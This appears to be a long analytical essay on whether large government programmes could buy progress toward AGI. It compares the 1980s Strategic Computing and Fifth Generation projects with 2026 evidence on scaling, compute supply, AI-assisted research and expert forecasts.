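Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in a series of essays in June 2025 that one missing discovery might be the whole task of building human-level AI. He reasons that humans invented farming, writing and physics with nobody to copy, so the brain must be able to work things out from scratch. He thinks most of this ability comes from one fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex and a few connected regions, guided by older parts of the brain through innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. Language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, so the huge cost of training them may be a poor guide to the cost of running the brain's method.

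Byrnes thinks that about 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what one high-end gaming card performs, would probably be enough for a human-level system running at human speed. At that rate, a person's whole education to the age of thirty, about a billion seconds, would take about 10²³ FLOP. Grok 3's training run took about 4,000 times as much. The human genome also suggests that the recipe is short. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or some 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Even a short recipe may be very hard to find, however.

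Byrnes guesses that once a system of this kind did anything impressive, its developers would need between zero and thirty more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Even at $1 million per person-year, that research would cost at most $30 million. This is close to the scenario in which Levin and Maas expected no runway to appear. A government could watch for all six of their signals and see nothing, because there would be no expensive stage to detect. A crash programme launched before then could only pay many people to try different approaches, and a small group with the right idea might reach superintelligence first.

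Large stocks of chips would become valuable immediately after such a discovery. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the 40% efficiency Berg and Ho assume, one chip could run four copies of Byrnes's system, and their pooled fleet of 27 million H100-equivalents could run more than 100 million, if memory allowed. The discovery might cost almost nothing, but most of the advantage would go to whoever already owned the hardware.

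Levin and Maas replied to the cheap-idea scenario with a list of megaprojects, arguing that past technologies had needed large engineering projects. The history of AI offers better examples. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, in 1986, but it did not win a major image-recognition contest until 2012, when there were enough chips and labelled pictures to make it work. GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. Byrnes can answer that much of this delay was a wait for compute, data and software that now exist. That is fair for the hardware, but developers also spent those years learning how to train large networks reliably, and a new algorithm would bring its own training problems.

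The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence does not need a giant data centre, but not that anyone is about to discover how the cortex learns. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed that even with as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, nobody would know how to connect them. Circuit elements are now plentiful. Byrnes's case would weaken if neuroscientists found that the cortex relied on many specialised circuits laid down by evolution, because an engineer would then have to copy many mechanisms instead of one.

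### What surveys of experts show

Muehlhauser reports a survey from 1972, the year of McCarthy's notes, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups, more than half of the total, were too optimistic.

Few surveys since then have asked about missing ideas. AAAI (2025), a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of the field, came closest. It asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI, and 76% thought success unlikely or very unlikely, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported. More than 60% thought that human-level reasoning would need a large contribution from symbolic methods, which is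 Marcus's view. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were from universities.

The result is less decisive than it looks. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, so the 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether these counted as a current approach. Someone who thinks only one more breakthrough is needed, and expects it next year, would also answer "unlikely". The panel's chapter on embodied AI also leaves the number open, saying that researchers "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a machine that acts in the world as well as a person.

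Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen if it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

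The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than they would be if they included the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by their median date gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

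| By the end of | Experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | Experts, allowing for the 20% chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The corrected figures put the experts' 50% date in the late 2050s, about thirty years after Hassabis's latest forecast, but the two forecasts are of different events. Hassabis's definition is harder to meet in most respects, though the institute's requires a product on sale under a price limit, success in every occupation, and agreement among a panel of people who may take years to be convinced. The institute did not ask the experts how many discoveries remained, so one who answered 2050 may have expected several breakthroughs or only slow engineering.

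The same panel underestimated how quickly the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over 3 hours. Such errors are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they are weaker evidence about an unidentified discovery than about a trend that forecasters can already measure.

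## Earlier national programmes in AI: Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each set out to build intelligent machines within about ten years. The American programme, Strategic Computing, cost about $100 million a year. That was roughly 0.002% of GDP, or a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Japan's Fifth Generation programme took a similarly small share of its economy. The two programmes are still the clearest cases of a government assuming that planning and money would be enough to produce machine intelligence.

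### The forecasts that came before

Researchers had been promising such machines since the 1950s. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1970 I. J. Good had moved his predicted date from 1978 to about 1994.

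Some of the best-known examples are unfair to the people quoted. Muehlhauser points out that Simon's 1960 remark that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one other mistake, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

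By the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard AI was, and DARPA and the British government had cut their funding. In Muehlhauser's view, the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, not human-level AI. An expert system applies if-then rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year.

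In 1984 Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, objected that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical as computers got cheaper, and that real advances would have to wait for future breakthroughs. The same year, a panel of senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared if expectations ran too high.

### Japan's bet on logic

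Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its ten-year cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and its staff at about 100 young engineers. According to the project's own *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, its planners believed that future computers would mainly draw logical inferences from large stores of knowledge, and they built the project around logic programming.

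In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts (Aiko is Ken's mother, Ken is Yumi's father) and rules (a parent's parent is a grandparent). The computer answers a question, such as who Yumi's grandmother is, by finding a proof. A question often has several possible lines of proof, so in principle a different processor can follow each one. The planners wanted a machine that made between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as a typical workstation of the time. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987), speaking for the institute that ran the project, thought logic programming extremely well suited to human language and expected it to support machine translation.

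The institute built five working parallel machines, along with a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. None of this led to a commercial success, because ordinary computers kept getting faster and soon outran the institute's machines. The engineers also had to compromise on the logic. When a pure logic program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another line of proof. This is hard to coordinate across many processors, so the project's languages made each process commit to one line and drop the others. Such programs run well in parallel but can miss answers that follow from their own rules.

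Speed was probably not the main obstacle. Faster inference helps only if the machine has the right facts and rules, and nobody knew how to supply the everyday knowledge that translation requires.

Other governments reacted to Japan's Fifth Generation project years before it had results to judge, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing*, their history of the American response, that many in Congress found Japan's challenge more alarming than the Soviet Union's. Computer scientists who wanted more money had little reason to reassure them. The alarm proved misplaced, as the fear of a German bomb had been, because the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the following decade.

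### Strategic Computing's pyramid

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the initiative, then withdrew its support. The historians never got full access to the agency's records and found better documents in the attics and garages of former staff.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the Strategic Computing plan as a pyramid. Shared tools, such as computer networks and a chip-making service, formed the base. The levels above were, in order, faster chips, computers with many processors, AI software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning, and military applications. Advances at each level would make the next one possible, and the whole programme would produce a general technology of machine intelligence.

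Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had the planners start from three applications and derive the software, computers and chips that each would need. The Good Science Project credits Cooper with selling the programme in Washington because he was willing to name products and Kahn was not. Kahn compared naming them in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they set out, what they would find. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the applications, one for each of the armed services, were also meant to appeal to those services.

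| Application | Goal set in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, inspect a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 demonstration; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Help a fighter pilot with navigation, communication and tactics, faster than events unfold | Some useful components; cancelled before completion |
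| Battle management (Navy) | Infer where enemy forces are, propose and simulate strikes, write the plan and explain it | Two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |

The planners gave figures for nearly every requirement. The land vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the machines of the day managed 30 to 40 million. The Navy's battle management system would need 20,000 rules. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, cites MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s whose 475 rules took twenty person-years to write. At that rate, the Navy's rules would have taken more than 800 person-years.

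In a July 1983 draft, the planners admitted that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that this created a problem for the application designers, who had to start work at once. Either they could count on new technology arriving on schedule, in which case the research was hardly ambitious, or they would have to build with what already existed.

### Why the pieces did not connect

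Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the vehicle, had to show progress at scheduled demonstrations, so it chose safe, narrow, existing methods over newer research. The software could follow the test road one day and lose it the next because of shadows, tracked-in dirt or low autumn sunlight. By 1987 the eight-ton vehicle could steer around plastic dustbins and had crossed open country on a route it chose from a map. But the Army had shown little interest in it, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

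University researchers had more freedom than Martin Marietta, but they did not find a general method either. DARPA asked Carnegie Mellon University to combine the work of about a dozen groups into one vision system. The team found it easier to write its own components than to integrate other groups' work, and by 1991 it had concluded that no single system could handle every kind of road.

Expert systems had a similar problem. DARPA paid two small companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to write general software that could work with any specialist's knowledge. They made progress on separate abilities, such as reasoning from alternative assumptions, but neither could combine them all in one tool. Contractors went back to writing a separate system for each task.

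Speech recognition, by contrast, reached its goal of recognising 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, using statistics instead of hand-written rules. The software estimated from recordings how likely a sound was to belong to a given word, and from text how likely one word was to follow another. Faster computers made these methods work better. The programme also produced faster computers, including machines with thousands of processors, but they did little for expert systems, because most such symbolic reasoning runs one step at a time.

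Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and budget cuts followed. *ARPA and SCI* blames the technology instead, arguing that vision and expert systems would have failed under any managers. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because the speech researchers met their targets under the same managers and budget cuts.

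Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had reached the same view of AI: "If you don't have the idea, you can't create it by a crash program." He cut the expert systems work, and DARPA shifted towards fast computers for scientific calculation. Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993.

The pyramid also meant that failure at one level could make the whole programme fail. If each of its five levels had an independent 80% chance of success, for example, the programme would have had only a 33% chance. Groves had faced similar odds but funded several methods of making bomb material. DARPA funded dozens of projects, but nearly all its work on expert knowledge assumed that people would write the rules by hand.

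### The signals in 1983

Levin and Maas say DARPA began with a "very primitive understanding" of what AGI would require. Applying their six signals to both programmes shows where understanding was lacking.

| Signal | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Clear for chips, parallel computers and speech; no known method for general vision or general expert systems | Clear for machines and programming languages; no known method for supplying everyday knowledge |
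| Known production function | For hardware only | For inference speed only |
| Capital intensity | Money bought computers but not rules that captured expertise | Money bought prototype machines but not knowledge |
| Parallelism | Many projects, few rival approaches to knowledge | One main approach |
| Feedback speed | Slow, and public demonstrations discouraged risk | Slow, with the full prototype due at the end |
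| Behaviour of key actors | Rising budgets, but open doubts among leading researchers | Strong government commitment and imitators abroad |

The first signal is the easiest to misread. The American plan had milestones, dates and target speeds for every level, and on paper it looked more complete than anything Groves had in 1942. The planners also set a target of 30,000 rules, but that measured the size of an expert system, not its judgement. Nobody had evidence that a system with fifteen times as many rules would better handle situations its builders had not foreseen.

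Levin and Maas describe Strategic Computing as pursuing what would now be called AGI. That overstates what DARPA committed to deliver, although Roland and Shiman say the programme's founders imagined machines that could see, hear, speak and think like people. Two of its three applications fell well short of even their narrower goals.

### Waste or foundation

In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen contrasts the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the almost unfunded work by which Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web, and wonders what would have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networking instead. DARPA had a strong networking group, but the group's manager kept it out of the programme.

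The disappointment also hurt the field. Under Schwartz, the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Still, much of the AI winter came from the private market, where start-ups had promised investors too much and cheaper workstations had replaced the specialised computers that many AI programs ran on. Strategic Computing was probably one of several causes.

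Arguments that the programmes had lasting value rest largely on results the planners treated as secondary. MOSIS, the chip-making service, let students and researchers submit a design and receive a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. It handled 1,880 projects in 1989, and several experimental parallel computers depended on it. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees. The Japanese project also trained a generation of researchers, and its work on parallel programming became more relevant in the 2000s, when single processors stopped getting much faster.

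Expert systems also had one striking success in DART, a program for planning military transport that helped move American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within months, though he had an obvious interest in defending that spending.

The land vehicle may have had the most important successors. Carnegie Mellon later built a vehicle that reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks, an approach Strategic Computing had largely passed over. *ARPA and SCI* traces this research through DARPA's driverless car races of the 2000s to Waymo's taxis.

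These benefits are real, but they are a better argument for steady research funding than for a sprint. DARPA was already paying for MOSIS before the programme began, and graduate training and new computer designs did not need a ten-year deadline or a robot scout. The deadline did help persuade Congress to fund the programme.

### How far the cases apply now

Neither programme can show what a Manhattan-scale effort would have achieved, because neither was that large. Two hundred times the money would presumably have bought far more rules and special-purpose machines. Some of it might have gone to neural networks, but *ARPA and SCI* cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying that computers were then thousands of times too slow for them and datasets thousands of times too small.

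The larger difference is that DARPA had no tested rule linking spending to ability. It could forecast how many rules a computer would apply each second, but expert systems needed almost none of the extra speed when it came. *ARPA and SCI* argues that deep learning is unlikely to repeat the failure of expert systems, mainly because of the way neural networks scale. The 1980s are therefore weak evidence that a crash programme would fail now.

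Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation are evidence of how a government might misjudge whether AI is ready for a large programme. In 1983 experienced people with a detailed schedule believed that it was, partly because some areas of AI were ready. Success in speech recognition gave no warning that vision would stall, and success in mathematics and programming today does not establish that continual learning or long-range planning will follow. Strategic Computing's autonomous land vehicle improved at almost every demonstration, but much of the improvement came from software its builders had fitted to the next test, so the demonstrations were a poor guide to how soon it could drive anywhere else.

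## Whether money now buys progress: the six signals in late 2026

DARPA had a detailed schedule in 1983 but no tested rule relating spending to AI ability. The leading AI companies of 2026 can predict part of what extra compute will do, and the industry spends a share of GDP several times the Manhattan Project's, but no company has published a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.

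### A recipe without a parts list

The closest thing to a public plan is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In his simplified description, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge collection of data, and then draws out the model's abilities with prompting and further training. Engineers know how to do each step, but they cannot predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki expects new ones when OpenAI's models pass the next threshold, but says he does not know what they will be. A government that launched a sprint on this plan could budget for a better model, but not for a particular missing ability such as continual learning, for which researchers have several partial methods and no agreed one.

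Levin and Maas wanted a goal as clear as setting off a bomb. OpenAI has one dated goal that comes close, which is to have an AI system by March 2028 that can advance deep learning research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards it. The goal is clearer than AGI because OpenAI can count the research tasks its agents complete. But it doesn't specify what else AGI needs, on the assumption that automated researchers will find out.

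### Pretraining loss as a production function

Pretraining loss is the best candidate for measuring part of the production function that Levin and Maas wanted. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03.

OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this sample. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to solve open mathematical problems in 2026.

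In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of what compute alone should do. Differentiating L = (C₀/C)^0.05 with respect to time gives

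dL/dt = −0.05 × g × L

where g is the continuous growth rate of training compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, as it had in the largest training runs, g is ln 4, or about 1.39. At a loss of 0.9, the loss should then fall by about 0.062 a year, and the yearly fall should shrink as L does. OpenAI's loss instead fell at about a third of that rate for more than three years, and then at two and a half times that rate.

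OpenAI falling behind and then catching up would explain both halves of the curve. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this is the best explanation so far. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements together and use idle computing capacity to scale up in a few quick steps.

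Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, almost exactly what the 2020 law predicts for fourfold annual growth in compute. The match may be partly luck, since the law came from ordinary text instead of OpenAI's code, and some of OpenAI's gains must have come from better methods. Still, no large new idea is needed to explain the curve as a whole. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to AI doing research, although he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

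Part of the bend may also be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token rises even if the model has not changed. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its progress in 2024 would look too slow. Mowshowitz doubts that the tokenizer change explains the acceleration.

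The next year should show whether OpenAI was only catching up. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68–0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate, but more than a year at the rate that fourfold growth in compute implies. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than its best public one, so it may find out first.

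Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that later reinforcement learning does not affect it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

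| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. A government that judged by loss alone would have backed GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four but comes third. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude models with nearly identical losses, from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet.

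No public scaling law for reinforcement learning is as simple or as well tested as the one for pretraining. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. If so, money buys progress fastest on the tasks developers choose to train for, which is a weaker claim than that it buys progress toward AGI in general.

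PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds two objections. Google DeepMind researchers think a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief thinks different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki concedes the second. He also notes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some of what people write is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence.

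### Where the compute goes

The size of a training run has become a poor guide to how good the model will be, so it is less clear how a big budget would translate into better models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Those models are much more capable than Grok 3, whose training run was the largest known in mid-2025 and used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

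Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $2 billion went to running models for customers and $5 billion to research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and models the company never released, and only a small part to the final training runs of its products. The proportions have probably changed because many more people now use AI. Still, a company that wants to speed up its research has to take chips from serving paying customers or buy more.

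In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by about 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better, though Epoch expects that pace to slow. A sprint that began tomorrow would therefore have to compete for a limited supply, using much of its money to buy chips that would otherwise go to other AI developers.

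Money also buys better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, with one recipe and one collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They could not compare the models by loss because the collections contained different kinds of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times over six years, or nearly doubling every year.

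Their models were trained with about ten million times less compute than a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so the split may be different at the frontier. The result still supports the view that money can buy progress. Collecting, filtering and cleaning text is closer to Ord's "grind" than to insight, and a laboratory can hire more people or rent more computers to do it. By Levin and Maas's test, research that depends mostly on compute and data is ready for a sprint.

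However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. These findings are some of the best evidence from inside a company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and interviewing staff.

### Whether agents turn money into research

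Levin and Maas doubted that hiring more researchers would bring proportionally more discoveries, but with AI agents a company's research is at least no longer limited by how many people it can hire. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, probably more than many of those researchers' salaries.

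The largest developers have published different evidence about what this kind of spending achieves. OpenAI's figures come from the same post, Anthropic's from its September post on the pace of AI development, and Google's from an October article in Decrypt.

| Where | What the figure measures | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours, handed to agents, that they completed unaided | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI |
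| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models |
| Google DeepMind | Rate of improvement on an internal capability index | Steady, with no significant speed-up by October 2026 | Google |
| Anthropic | Rate of improvement on its capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

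Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each company counted. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% is not a share of all research. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the gain. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, handing over the task saves about 0.2 hours on average. At 46% it saves about 0.9 hours, more than four times as much. If checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would lose time on average at either rate.

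Anthropic's 26% covers a broader range of work, but the company used its own models to determine who had led it. METR's interviews suggest a more modest role for AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report on METR's findings, reports that staff said research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Even when an AI system leads a piece of work, a person may have already chosen its purpose and method.

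Google measured results instead of labour. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have meant the weeks after the October analysis, or been speaking loosely. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If improvements get harder to find as models get better, a laboratory could rely heavily on AI just to maintain its old pace.

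METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Nobody credited AI agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have been late to train on reasoning at a large scale. If agents were responsible, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses them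 heavily, to have sped up a second time. METR saw evidence that is not public and may answer this objection. For now, the evidence seems to support the doubling well, but not the 80%.

Individual productivity is even harder to turn into a rate of progress. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If research progress depends on labour raised to the power a, and everything else stays fixed, 12 times the labour doubles progress when a is about 0.28. METR's *Notes*, an index of the group's informal research, includes a similar case from July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argued that this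 plausibly meant individual researchers were more than twice as productive. In the same model, eight times the labour would double progress if a were one third.

On these numbers, a hundredfold increase in agents would speed up research a lot, but only about four- or fivefold unless experiments and computers grew as well.

METR has also measured an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget up to which AI agents working alone do research at least as cheaply as people. In July 2026 it was between $0 and $3,300, depending on the task. Above that, hiring a person was better value. A sprint that spent billions on autonomous agents in July would have been a bad investment, though the horizon does not measure how much agents speed up the people who use them. METR thinks a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would settle that, but nobody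 has run one on the scale needed.

Sceptics think the benchmarks have misled almost everyone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that real tasks are messier, that AI completes much shorter ones than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's internal figures rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and real research has few of them. METR found in March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a popular programming test.

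*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about relying on benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) agrees that measurement is getting harder but finds that the abilities AI research needs are improving rapidly. Naam's evidence is a reason to assume a lower level of automation today, but the trend is still upward, since OpenAI's success rate on the tasks it tracks doubled in seven months.

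### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Levin and Maas noted that some tests take a fixed time however much money is spent. AI research has some of these tests, but fewer than drug development or rocketry. At 40% of its theoretical speed, an H100 chip would finish one of Patel and Han's 10¹⁹ FLOP experiments in about seven hours, so a laboratory with thousands of chips can test thousands of small ideas in a day.

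Larger tests have to run one after another, as Berg and Ho pointed out in their estimate of what a national project could do. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs usually take three to four months, and puts the gap between OpenAI's March model and its successor at five to six months. A company that needed to learn from each full-sized run before starting the next could complete at most three or four a year, however many agents it had.

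Agents also compete with experiments for chips. If a laboratory has 100,000 chips and gives half of them to agents, the agents may propose experiments far faster than the other half can run them. Adding agents then lengthens the queue. This is one reason the number of research agents can grow much faster than the rate of progress, and why Google credited its own gains to compute.

So far the limits do not seem to have stopped anyone. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed much of the supporting analysis from the public version.

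### Whether AI can supply the missing ideas

Pachocki's most ambitious argument is that AI may find new ideas for pretraining as suddenly as it found proofs. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He writes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everybody missed for years, so something similar could happen in that field "as soon as 2027".

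The mathematical record is strong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker.

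Larger results followed. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that computing the permanent, unlike the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs on his blog. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared that month. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. Nobody had found such spaces before, so the result is hard to dismiss as a recombination of known answers.

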